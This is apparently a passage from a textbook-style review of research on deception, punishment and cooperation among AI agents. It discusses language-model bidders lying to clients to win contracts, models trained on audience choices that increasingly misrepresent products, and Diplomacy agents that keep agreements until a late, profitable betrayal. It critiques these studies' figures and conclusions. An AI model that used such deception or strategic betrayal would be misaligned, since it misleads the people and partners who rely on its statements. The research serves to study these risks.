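*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where choosers, unlike those above, never learn what a partner did. In its Bidding Arena, two language-model agents compete for a contract in each of 50 invented scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. The junior developer charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the senior developer needs only 10 days but charges $6,500. An honest bidder has to admit that it can't meet either the deadline or the budget.

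The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. It is prompted to consider whether each bidder promised to meet the requirements, whether the terms are competitive, and whether the bidder sounds reliable. The session ends when the client picks a winner, before any website could be delivered late or over budget. A separate auditor model compares the bids with the bidders' true profiles, but the client never sees its findings.

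Six models played the bidders. When each made a single bid and the prompt didn't mention deception, the auditor found at least one false claim in 84 to 94% of sessions. With explicit permission to mislead, the range was 90 to 98%. Letting bidders question each other over several turns didn't stop the lying, which is unsurprising because rivals couldn't check the claims either.

The exact rates are doubtful because they don't match the share of turns that contained a lie, which the paper also reports. The two measures should be identical when there is only one turn, but for the sessions without permission the paper gives the share of turns as 36 to 64%. Even the lower figures mean that lying was common.

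After a session, the first bidder reviewed the result and rewrote its strategy. When allowed to deceive, Alibaba's Qwen raised its win rate from 0.12 to 0.56, and the other five models also won more often. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy.

The experiment can't establish that lying is stable. Testing that would require a population of liars, some honest newcomers, and several generations in which the more successful type spreads. Here, one bidder revised its strategy once, and the client didn't adapt at all, although a client that kept receiving late websites would presumably stop believing promises about deadlines. A lie also couldn't hurt the bidder later, so q in the deterrence condition was zero, and any lie that helped win the contract was worth telling.

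It isn't clear that lying caused the rise in wins. Qwen lied in 94% of sessions before the revision and 98% after it, and false claims per session fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82. The share of its turns that contained a lie rose from 70% to 82%, but the agent may mostly have learned to write better bids. The starting win rates are also odd. The client had to name a winner, so the two bidders' win rates should add up to 100%, yet in the single-bid sessions the first bidder won 7% of the time on average and the second 3%.

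The paper also compares agents steered towards honesty with agents steered towards deception, using three models and ten scenarios. Google's Gemini won every contract after honesty guidance, so it didn't need to be steered towards deception to succeed. But the "honest" agents still lied in about 40% of their turns. With honesty guidance, Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without guidance. The paper attributes this to the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but it measured false claims, not effort. When the agents reused their strategies in nine new scenarios, Gemini and Qwen won every time with deceptive strategies, while Qwen won 67% of the time with an honest one. This is some evidence that lying transfers more easily, at least to other clients who can't check the agents' claims.

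According to the honesty guidance, agents should not lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation, but in the Bidding Arena agents had no reputation and nobody could catch them lying.

### Training models to win over an audience

An agent that rewrites its strategy once has little time to adapt. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, on an audience's choices. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people said which they preferred and why. The researchers trained the model on the winning version and, in the method shown here, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They prompted the models to stay truthful.

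The table shows how often the audience preferred the trained model to the original, and how often another model flagged its messages as misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other two tasks).

| Task and model | Comparisons won after training | Flagged messages before | Flagged messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
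| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen on social media. The relative increase is large, but more than 95% of the messages were still not flagged as disinformation. Llama's disinformation on social media fell while its posts became more popular, so winning an audience doesn't always require more falsehood. The summary reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

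El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by traits such as age and income instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation in sales rose again, by 18% on average, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average. The effect on sales pitches therefore looks more reliable than the others.

The trained Llama model's product descriptions also appealed more to human participants, who preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Like the simulated audience, the participants chose between descriptions and didn't receive the products. According to the paper, real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims, which might reduce the problem.

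### Whether choosers learn the outcome

The Q-learning agents and the bidders both competed to be chosen. Everyone could see a Q-learning agent's last move before the next choice, but the client in the Bidding Arena never found out what it had bought. A liar can lose future partners if choosers learn the outcome, but when they see only the pitch, competition favors whatever makes it attractive, and a false claim is often more attractive than the truth.

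Ratings may not keep sellers honest if other buyers see them too late. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o agents played both buyers and sellers. Buyers learned a product's true quality after paying and could rate the seller, but other buyers saw the ratings only some rounds later. Sellers still misrepresented quality when ratings were the only restraint. During the delay, h, the share of buyers who have heard about the misrepresentation, is close to zero. The researchers also cite a study of eBay in which sellers received 44% more negative feedback shortly before they left the site, when they had few future customers to lose.

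In Yang and colleagues' marketplace, the threat of lost sales made sellers more honest only when combined with the note that told them to reconsider. A placebo note with the same timing showed that the interruption alone didn't explain the change. Simply stating the reputation rule in the prompt didn't produce the same self-correcting reasoning. Buyers finding out and going elsewhere made these sellers more honest only if the sellers also connected the lost sales with what they had written.

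## Penalties and binding agreements

Losing customers hurts a liar only if it needs their business later. A *sanction*, a deliberate loss imposed on an agent that lied or broke an agreement, can deter even a seller that never expects to trade again. If the seller keeps what it gained but pays a penalty F when caught, a lie in a single sale fails to pay when

**g ≤ qF**

If a lie gains the liar 3 and is discovered half the time, the penalty F must be at least 6. A smaller penalty was enough in the inspection game because the liar also had to refund its gain. The formula leaves out the payoff that somebody must give up to impose the penalty.

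### Who pays for the punishment

Suppose ten buyers deal with the same laptop seller, and a credible threat of punishment would save each of them 1. To carry out the threat, one buyer must collect evidence and file a complaint, which costs that buyer 4. The group would gain 6 overall, but the buyer who files would lose 3 while each of the others gains 1. If all ten leave the complaint to somebody else, the seller goes unpunished.

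This is *second-order free riding*, which means benefiting from punishment without helping to provide it. A shop that stops sending stock to a partner that cheated it doesn't face this problem, because the punishment also protects the shop.

Some communities also punish those who fail to punish, a rule known as a *metanorm*. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) point out in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* that this can go on forever, because somebody then has to punish those who don't enforce the metanorm. A common fund that everybody has to pay into before trading starts can stop the regress, because it is obvious who hasn't paid, even if nobody has cheated yet.

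### Punishers who profit

Another solution is to reward punishers. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested this with groups of five reinforcement learners that played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. After each round, agents could punish, which lowered the punisher's payoff by 10 and the target's by 3. Depending on the run, the punisher could be the target's partner, an uninvolved agent, or either. Agents had public reputations, which improved when they punished a defector and worsened when they punished a cooperator. In half of the set-ups, agents could also choose their partners by reputation.

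The researchers tried two bonuses for punishing a defector. With a bonus of 7, the punisher still lost 3 overall, and no population learned to punish or cooperate. A punisher's good reputation didn't make up for the loss by attracting better partners, though in theory it could have. With a bonus of 12, punishers gained 2 overall, and cooperation emerged in every set-up.

When only partners could punish each other, agents often punished cooperators for roughly the first 140 episodes, which discouraged cooperation. They then learned to punish only defectors, and cooperation rose quickly around episode 350. Punishment by uninvolved agents led to more cooperation, but these agents never entirely stopped punishing cooperators, so the population earned less in total. Populations with both kinds of punishment cooperated the most and earned the least.

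The bonus for punishing was four times what the offender lost, so fines could not have covered it. The simulation supplied it instead, and its rules also defined which acts deserved punishment. When fewer agents defected, punishers had fewer chances to earn the bonus and punished less. Where partners punished each other and couldn't choose whom they played, this led to small cycles of free riding and punishment.

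Those agents sent no messages. Clark and Kimbrough (2017) modelled the punishment of false signals in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*. In their model, the punisher's profit comes from the liar. The idea came from paper wasps, whose facial markings show how aggressive they are.

The model has 3,000 agents in three castes of low, medium and high aggression. Each agent signals a caste, truthfully or not. A weak agent can bluff, and a strong one can pose as weak to lure others into fights they can't win. When two agents meet, one of them sees the other's signal and decides whether to fight or flee. The more aggressive agent wins, or the richer one if both belong to the same caste. Winners from the low, medium and high castes take 25, 50 and 75% of an honest loser's resources, and 25 percentage points more if the loser signals falsely. Punishing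 liars therefore benefits the winner, and even liars punish other liars. When an agent loses nearly everything, a newcomer replaces it and copies the signalling of a successful agent in the same caste.

At the start, 85% of the agents were liars. After 2 million encounters, lying had disappeared from the middle caste and almost disappeared from the other two. When the researchers halved the settings, the middle caste still became honest, but about a third of the high caste and many agents in the low caste kept lying. At a tenth of the original settings, the high caste didn't change.

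Clark and Kimbrough conclude that moderate punishment allows a lasting mixture of honesty and deception. Their evidence is weak because they reduced four settings together: the agents' starting resources, the cost of fleeing, and the shares that winners took from honest and from dishonest losers. Milder punishment therefore came with slower turnover. At the lowest settings, an average of one high-caste agent died in 2 million encounters, compared with about 10,000 at the highest, so there was almost no selection. At the middle settings, lying in the high caste was still declining. It is also unclear what the liars gained. As the paper describes it, an encounter changed only the resources of the agent that chose whether to fight, and only the other agent's signal mattered. The model does show that a severe penalty can nearly eliminate lying when the punisher benefits from imposing it, even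 if no one remembers past lies.

### Fining a language model

People often punish free riders even when they lose money by doing so. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares language models with people in a public goods game in which members of a four-person group could pay to fine one another. This option raised people's last-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered those of language-model agents by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size.

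The agents don't seem to have used fines to retaliate, since the fines an agent received in one round barely correlated with those it imposed in the next. Some agents fined the most generous contributor at the start, before they had any history to respond to. In Seyedin and colleagues' public goods game, by contrast, Qwen contributed far more when a manager could impose fines. The experiments used different models and rules, so they don't show that fines from a manager work better than fines between equals.

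A fine can deter an agent only if it affects what the agent does next. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists possible sanctions, including negative rewards, limits on what an agent may do, and exclusion from the network. Negative rewards work directly on an agent that is still learning, but a language model that has finished training will behave as before unless the penalty appears in its prompt or its operator intervenes.

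*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed rulebook for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, therefore doesn't rely on deterrence alone. Its sanctions escalate from warnings to rate limits, suspensions and bans. Even if an agent remembers nothing between sessions, a rate limit reduces the harm it can do, and a sanction can alert the agent's operator to the problem.

### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

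In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied sanctions in a much more complicated setting. Seven players compete for control of Europe. Players' armies and fleets can support one another's, so players benefit from coordinating. They negotiate before every turn and then all move at once, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

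The researchers started with agents that had learned to play Diplomacy without communicating, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. They added two ways for agents to make agreements, both using formal offers instead of the ordinary language that Meta's Diplomacy program CICERO uses. In one, two agents could agree to stay out of each other's territory for the next turn. In the other, they could agree on the exact moves each would make.

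An agent judged a possible agreement by simulating the next turn with and without it and estimating the players' chances of winning in each case. When agreeing on exact moves, the agents looked for deals with a high product of the two sides' gains, a standard called the *Nash bargaining solution*. For example, a deal that raises both sides' chances by 3 percentage points scores 3 × 3 = 9, while one that raises them by 5 and 1 scores 5 × 1 = 5. This favours deals that the other side has good reason to accept.

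As long as agreements were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as silent agents when they agreed on exact moves, and up to 56% more often when they could agree only on peace.

The researchers then introduced agents that could break agreements, which they called deviators. A *simple deviator* made the same deals as an honest agent and then moved as if it had made none. A *conditional deviator* assumed that its partner would keep the deal and looked for the best move against it. It broke its word whenever that seemed even slightly better. Conditional deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements. (Whether their broken promises were also lies is partly a matter of definition. They chose their moves only after making a deal, but by a rule that gave no weight to having promised.)

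Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. Some agents cut off contact, refusing to make any more deals for the rest of the game with a player that had broken one with them. Others became *sanctioning agents*, which from then on picked the move with the highest value of

**own chance of winning − offender's chance of winning**

Suppose one move gives the sanctioning agent a 20% chance of winning and the offender 30%, while another gives them 18% and 22%. The scores are −10 and −4, so the agent picks the second move. It gives up 2 percentage points to take 8 from the offender, and the other five players gain 10 between them without doing anything, which is second-order free riding again.

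Cutting off contact greatly reduced the advantage of breaking agreements, and in some line-ups the deviators won less often than the agents they had cheated. Sanctioning worked better. When sanctioning agents outnumbered conditional deviators, the deviators won much less often than the sanctioning agents. As long as every agent kept its agreements, both defences preserved the full benefits of making them.

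### Waiting for the right moment

A conditional deviator turns others against it early in the game for small gains. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a more patient one, called a *learned deviator*. It kept every agreement until the immediate gain from breaking one was above a threshold while the other players' ability to retaliate was below another. From then on it acted like a conditional deviator. The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and played more than 40,000 games with each, always with one deviator against six sanctioning agents.

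| Best-performing learned deviator | Peace agreements | Exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won than a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The last row is a relative difference. If each game has one winner, a player with a 1.7% advantage wins about 14.5% of games, while each of the other players wins about 14.3%. The deviator waited to betray until it could gain a lot and its opponents were too weak to do much about it, so the high share of wins after a betrayal doesn't show that betrayal caused them.

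All moves in Diplomacy are public, so the detection probability q is 1 and only the size of the penalty changes over the game. The penalty shrinks because a victim has many turns and units with which to retaliate early on but few near the end, when the deterrence condition fails. Human players sometimes use the same strategy, keeping their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game.

The sanctioning agents were not in equilibrium either. The learned deviator earned slightly more than they did, so a sanctioning agent could gain by occasionally breaking agreements. If many players broke agreements, punishing them all would cut substantially into the sanctioning agents' own rewards, giving them a reason to stop punishing. The researchers conclude that a population of sanctioning agents is only near equilibrium, and that further learning could gradually make it less cooperative. They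 suggest having agents play several games against the same opponents, or adding reputations or courts.

The experiment also involved little learning. Kramár and colleagues programmed in the sanctions, whereas Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents had to discover punishment and did so only when it was profitable. The networks that chose moves and estimated the chances of winning stayed fixed, and only the deviator's two thresholds adapted. A deviator that could relearn its whole strategy might find better opportunities.

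### A contract that makes cooperation the best move

Two agents can sign a contract in advance that removes the gain from breaking a promise, instead of punishing the breach afterwards. For example, the two laptop shops could sign a contract for a single swap, with the same payoffs as before, under which a shop that sends nothing pays the other 1.5. If neither sends anything, the payments cancel out. The table shows what one shop earns.

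| | Other shop sends stock | Other shop sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Send stock, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Send nothing, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Send stock, with contract | 2 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Send nothing, with contract | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1 |

Without the contract, each shop does better by sending nothing, whatever the other does. The contract reverses this, making it better to send stock by 0.5 in either case. Both shops want to sign because each expects to earn 2 with the contract and 1 without it. In general, the payment has to exceed both T − R, the gain from cheating a shop that sends stock, and P − S, the loss from sending stock to a shop that doesn't. Both equal 1 in this example.

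The example, with 3 added to every payoff, comes from Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*. They proved a much more general result for games in which every agent sees the full situation and all moves. One agent proposes a contract that shifts rewards between agents depending on what they do, and it takes effect only if everyone accepts. If the agents can write sufficiently detailed contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. (An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if it doesn't depend on threats that an agent would not want to carry out.)

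In equilibrium the proposer takes the entire gain from the contract, and the other agents do no better than they would have without one, so the proof does not guarantee a fair split. For example, one of the laptop shops could charge a signing fee of just under 1 and earn almost 3, and the other shop would still be slightly better off signing than refusing.

Contracts can also dictate actions instead of payments, but *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) notes that such contracts can be harder to specify and enforce. An agent may have to state what everyone should do in every possible situation. And without payments, an agent won't agree to do something that helps only others. Christoffersen and colleagues use a game in which agents eat apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean. No agent will sign a contract that requires it to clean the river for free,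 but an agent may accept a fee for each polluted square it cleans.

A contract about deliveries rewards delivery, but not necessarily honesty. A shop with nothing to spare this week pays the same 1.5 whether it gave warning or made a false promise. The shops could instead agree that a shop pays only if it promises stock and doesn't send it. A shop with nothing to spare would then earn 1 by giving warning, since neither side sends anything, and 3 minus the payment by promising falsely. Lying would still earn more with a payment of 1.5, so the payment would have to be at least 2.

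### Deposits held by a third party

In Christoffersen and colleagues' games, the program transfers the payments automatically, so nobody can break a contract. Without automatic transfers, a shop that owes 1.5 may refuse to pay, or may close its account. To prevent this, the shop can deposit D with a third party before the sale. The shop gets D back if the battery passes a test, and the buyer gets it if the battery fails.

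Taking a new identity doesn't help the seller, because it would leave its money behind. The buyer also has a reason to pursue the case, which reduces second-order free riding. But a buyer who collects D when a battery fails has a reason to say it failed even if it didn't, so the evidence has to come from someone who doesn't profit from the result.

Mistakes in the test are expensive for honest sellers. Let q be the chance that the test exposes a bad battery and e the chance that it wrongly fails a good one. A liar loses qD on average and an honest seller loses eD, so honesty pays when

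**g ≤ (q − e)D**

If q = 0.5 and e = 0.1, deterring a lie worth 3 requires a deposit of 7.5. An honest seller then loses 0.75 per sale on average, a quarter of what it earns. With a better test (q = 0.9 and e = 0.02), a deposit of 3.4 is enough, and the honest seller loses 0.07 per sale on average. A more accurate test therefore allows a smaller deposit and reduces honest sellers' losses.

The seller also can't use the deposit during the test, which may take weeks for a battery. To sell ten laptops at once under the less accurate test, a seller has to raise 75 in advance, and a poor but honest one may not be able to. And both sides have to trust whoever holds the deposit.

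### Mediators that act for both sides

A *mediator* is a third party that chooses a move for an agent. Suppose each laptop shop can let a mediator load the van, and everybody knows the mediator's rule. If both shops delegate, the mediator sends stock from both. If only one delegates, the mediator sends nothing from that shop.

| | Other shop delegates | Other shop sends stock | Other shop sends nothing |
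|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Send stock | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Send nothing | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the other shop also delegates. Delegation works much like CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with copies of itself, but the shops don't have to read each other's code. Nobody has to collect a fine or prove that anyone broke a promise.

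However, a mediator can only make moves that the agents can delegate to it. For example, it can load a van if it has access to the warehouse, but it can't make a seller reveal what they know about a battery.

### Comparing the mechanisms in language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts on the same language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points. Every combination of models played every game three times, except under reputation, where partners changed from round to round. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

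The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and two less familiar ones. In the *traveller's dilemma*, two sellers each set a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, both earn that price. Otherwise the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2. If both set the highest price, each earns 5, but either could earn 6 by lowering its price to 4. In the *trust game*, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a business, which decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

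Under repetition and reputation, the chance of another round was 0.8, and agents saw outcomes from the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents met a new partner each round and saw that partner's past games. In one version, they also saw the past games of the partner's earlier partners. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design and the agents voted on which to use. Each agent then decided whether to delegate to the mediator or accept the contract. A contract took effect only if all the agents accepted it.

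The table scales payoffs so that 0 is what agents earn if everybody defects and 1 is what they earn if everybody cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' games | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not tested |
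| Reputation, partner's own games only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts did best on average, and their advantage was greatest in the public goods game, where repetition achieved little. But repetition did best in the trust game.

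Differences in incentives can't fully explain these results. Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each mechanism, as long as the chance of another round is high enough in those with several rounds. Universal defection is also an equilibrium under all of them. The mechanisms differ in how much the agents have to work out for themselves. With repetition or reputation, each agent has to guess how others will respond to its moves. Once a good contract is in force, cooperating is the move with the highest payoff. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. One good proposal is enough, provided the agents recognise it and vote for it.

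The models seem to have handled reputation poorly. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history. They also cooperated more when the chance of another round was lower, although in theory they should have cooperated less. The models had no shared rule for judging others, such as one of the leading eight, so the result doesn't show how well reputation would work with such a rule.

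For the last column, the researchers used replicator dynamics, starting with equal shares of all six models and increasing the shares of the better earners over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, this eliminated the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it favoured models that cooperated under the mechanism, and payoffs rose to about 1. This is encouraging because it means pressure to earn more needn't destroy cooperation. But the population included only six fixed models, none of which had trained to exploit the mechanism.

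An average can also hide losses for one side. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned from full cooperation, because other agents were paying it. Claude scored 0.56, and in the public goods game it earned an average of 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everybody had defected, although its results varied widely. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. That problem mostly disappeared after selection, as the models that occasionally defected became rarer.

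CoopEval measures cooperation, not truthfulness. No player has private information about a battery or makes a promise it could secretly plan to break. The program also has access to every move and makes every payment, so the high score for contracts depends on perfect verification and enforcement.

### Contracts that agents have to keep themselves

Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested language models in a simulation where nothing forces the parties to a contract to keep it. A supplier and a customer negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language, then carry it out over several weeks while prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing.

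A well-drafted contract did little on its own to make the models comply. When their partner was cooperative, they broke it in 16 to 90% of episodes, even when it was easy to keep. Directly instructing them not to break it, or adding institutional incentives, reduced this to between 2.8 and 13.1%, but the models also earned significantly less.

The models also drafted poor contracts when conditions were uncertain. In one highly unpredictable environment, only three of nine pairs of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. Unless prompted, the models didn't include clauses for what should happen if something went wrong. Without such clauses, it is harder to judge whether a party has broken the contract, for example when a courier strike stops a supplier's delivery.

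Enforcement would help only with terms that somebody can check. The laptop shops have to raise the payment in their original contract from just over 1 to just over 2 if a missing delivery can be proved half the time, and no payment is large enough if it can never be proved. A battery contract has a further limit because a seller with a faulty testing tool pays as much as a liar. This gives sellers a reason to check their tools, but it also penalizes honest sellers for mistakes they couldn't have avoided.

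## Whether learning agents find the honest outcome

A contract or a reputation system can make honesty an equilibrium, but a dishonest equilibrium usually exists alongside it. Agents that learn by trial and error change their behavior in small steps from wherever they start, in response to how the others are behaving at the time. They don't compare the two equilibria and choose the better one.

### The share of honest agents at the start

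In the laptop market, a trusted seller earns 3 per round, a distrusted one earns 1, a lie gains 3, and the chance of another round is δ = 0.8. Suppose every buyer with a bad battery returns the laptop, and the platform asks another seller, picked at random, to test it. Honest sellers report the bad battery and liars hide it, so the detection probability q equals x, the share of sellers who are honest.

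An honest seller earns 15 in total. A seller who lies until somebody reports it earns

(6 + 4x)/(0.2 + 0.8x)

which is 30 when every seller lies and 10 when nearly all are honest. The two types earn the same when **x = 3/8**, or 37.5%. Under replicator dynamics, honest sellers gain ground above that share and lose ground below it, so the market ends up either all honest or all lying.

If sellers are copied in proportion to their earnings, a market that starts with 45% honest sellers has 59% after five generations and 83% after ten. Under the same rules and payoffs, a market that starts with 30% has 17% after five generations and 2% after ten.

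An outcome's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points that lead to it. Kane and Zollman measured basins by counting how many random mixtures of strategies led to honest begging. In the laptop market, solving the deterrence condition for q gives the edge of the basin, so anything that makes exposure more expensive also lets honesty spread from a smaller initial share of honest sellers. At δ = 0.9 the threshold falls to 17%, and the market that began with 30% honest sellers would become honest too.

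These thresholds matter for learners as well as for evolving populations, because replicator dynamics is also a limiting case of reinforcement learning, as *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* points out. But real learners are noisier, and according to Garrido-Merchán, noisy independent learners tend to select the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, even if another would give everyone a higher payoff. In a symmetric game with two strategies, that is the equilibrium whose strategy does better against a partner equally likely to play either one.

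Among the shops that swap surplus stock, retaliators do better than defectors at δ = 0.6 only if they make up more than two-thirds of the population, so defection is risk-dominant. At δ = 0.9 they need to make up only more than a ninth, so noise favours retaliation.

### Learners that had no need to signal

Catteeuw and Manderick (2016), in *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals*, compared the stable outcomes of the Sir Philip Sidney game, the begging game described earlier, with the outcomes agents learned. Half of the senders were needy and would die without the resource. A healthy sender who didn't get it survived with probability 0.8, as did a receiver who gave it away. Each agent's payoff was its own chance of survival plus a fraction r of the other's, and signalling reduced the sender's chance of survival by a fraction c.

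The 100 agents were simple Q-learners. Each agent estimated the payoff of every option it had, with separate estimates for being needy or not when it was the sender, and for each signal it could see when it was the receiver. After a game, it moved the estimate for the option it had chosen a tenth of the way towards the payoff it had just received. It chose the option with the highest estimate 99% of the time and picked at random otherwise. The estimates started high so that agents would try every option early on. Each agent played about 10,000 games in each role, and the researchers averaged 100 runs for every combination of c and r.

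Honest signalling was evolutionarily stable over a large range of c and r values, but the learners reached it in only a small part of that range, near c = 0.15 and r = 0.24. In most of the rest, senders never signalled and receivers always gave.

The payoffs explain why. At c = 0.2 and r = 0.75, honest signalling is an equilibrium that earns the sender 1.48 and the receiver 1.50 on average. Both do better in another equilibrium, where the sender stays silent and the receiver always gives, earning 1.60 and 1.55 respectively. The learners never settled on honest signalling when another equilibrium was better for one side and no worse for the other. They sometimes settled on it when each side preferred a different equilibrium, and reliably did when it was the only equilibrium without such an alternative.

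Oddly, when c was 0.2, honest signalling became more common as the agents' interests diverged, because giving to everybody was no longer worthwhile for receivers. Honest signalling stopped abruptly at r = 0.25, because below that point a receiver does better by keeping the resource, even when the sender is needy.

### Honesty where it isn't stable

Catteeuw and Manderick also found partly honest signalling where full honesty is unstable. At c = 0.1 and r = 0.25, needy senders almost always signalled and healthy ones bluffed about half the time. Receivers gave to about 90% of those who signalled and to none of those who stayed silent.

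The researchers suggest that this mixture is an equilibrium and that senders had learned the best rate of bluffing, but the payoffs don't support that. In the game's hybrid equilibrium, healthy senders would bluff 16% of the time and receivers would give to 62% of those who signal. At the bluffing rate the learners reached, a receiver would earn more on average by keeping the resource after a signal (1.06) than by giving it (1.025).

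The way the agents learned probably made them too trusting. A receiver that keeps the resource will eventually meet several needy senders in a row, which pulls its estimate for keeping below 1.025. It then switches to giving and tries keeping only about once in 200 signals, so it can take a long time to discover its mistake. Healthy senders can get stuck staying silent in the same way after a few failed bluffs. Some of the honesty and trust in this population may therefore be errors that the agents were slow to correct.

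The measure of honesty can also mislead. In games where the receiver never gave, half of all outcomes counted as honest because healthy senders stayed silent and got nothing, just as honest ones would. Needy senders also stayed silent, so silence carried no information.

### A signalling experiment with nothing to hide

*Maynard Smith revisited* put pairs of Q-learners through 500 rounds of the same game, the first 50 at random, and repeated this 1,000 times for each set of payoffs. Senders could stay silent, signal weakly or signal strongly. The table shows how often each side learned the strategy the researchers expected, at the learning settings that worked best.

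| Value placed on the other's survival (r) | Sender learned never to signal | What the receiver mostly learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.3% | Always keep (97.1%) |
| 0.8 | 46.1% | Always give (94.6%) |
| 0.9 | 82.4% | Always give (48.2%) |

The other payoffs also varied between the rows, so the differences aren't due to r alone. In the last row, giving was only slightly better than keeping, and in 38.5% of runs the receivers alternated between the two. When two options have almost the same payoff, learners often fail to find the better one.

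The researchers conclude that the game provides no incentive for honest signalling, although Maynard Smith designed it to show how such signalling could be stable. Their experiment can't establish this, because the sender was either always needy or always healthy within any run, so a signal had nothing to reveal. As the paper describes the learning rule, the receiver also couldn't respond to the current signal, because its choice depended on both players' moves in the previous round. A sender gains from a costly signal only if the receiver responds to it. Catteeuw and Manderick let the sender's condition vary and let receivers respond to signals, and their learners sometimes signalled honestly.

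The two studies do agree that agents may settle on generosity without communication. Nobody lies in that outcome, but the receiver doesn't learn who is needy, which a designer may have wanted.

### Late rewards and moving partners

Many reinforcement learners discount the next round's reward by a factor γ below 1. In the deterrence condition, this is equivalent to lowering the continuation probability from δ to γδ. With δ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, a laptop seller acts as if the chance of another round were 0.4. Permanently losing the buyers' trust then counts as a loss of 1.33 instead of 8, so the seller will tell a lie worth 3 even if exposure is certain.

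A patient learner also has to work out which action caused the loss. If a buyer takes six weeks to discover a weak battery, the seller will have described many other laptops by then. A seller that attributes the drop in sales to its most recent description may learn to avoid a description that was honest.

Learning is also harder when an agent's partners are learning too, because its best reply keeps changing. In Kane and Zollman's model of the begging game, populations that contain only the strategies of the hybrid equilibrium never reach it. They circle around it forever, as bluffing and trust rise and fall in turn.

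Such cycles can be hard to notice. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where the shares of the three strategies rotate endlessly under replicator dynamics but the average payoff stays at zero, because every win is somebody else's loss. The same is true of the game between deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators described earlier. A developer who watched only the average reward might think that training had settled, even while deception was rising from rare to common. A better test is to train a new agent against the current population and measure how much it can gain.

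### Learning to give advice

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied a version of the Crawford–Sobel model of cheap talk in which the sender was a Q-learner. The sender saw one of 21 numbers between 0 and 1 and chose one of 21 messages. It mostly sent the messages that had earned the most, and explored less over time. The receiver didn't learn, but always knew the sender's current habits and chose the best estimate given the message.

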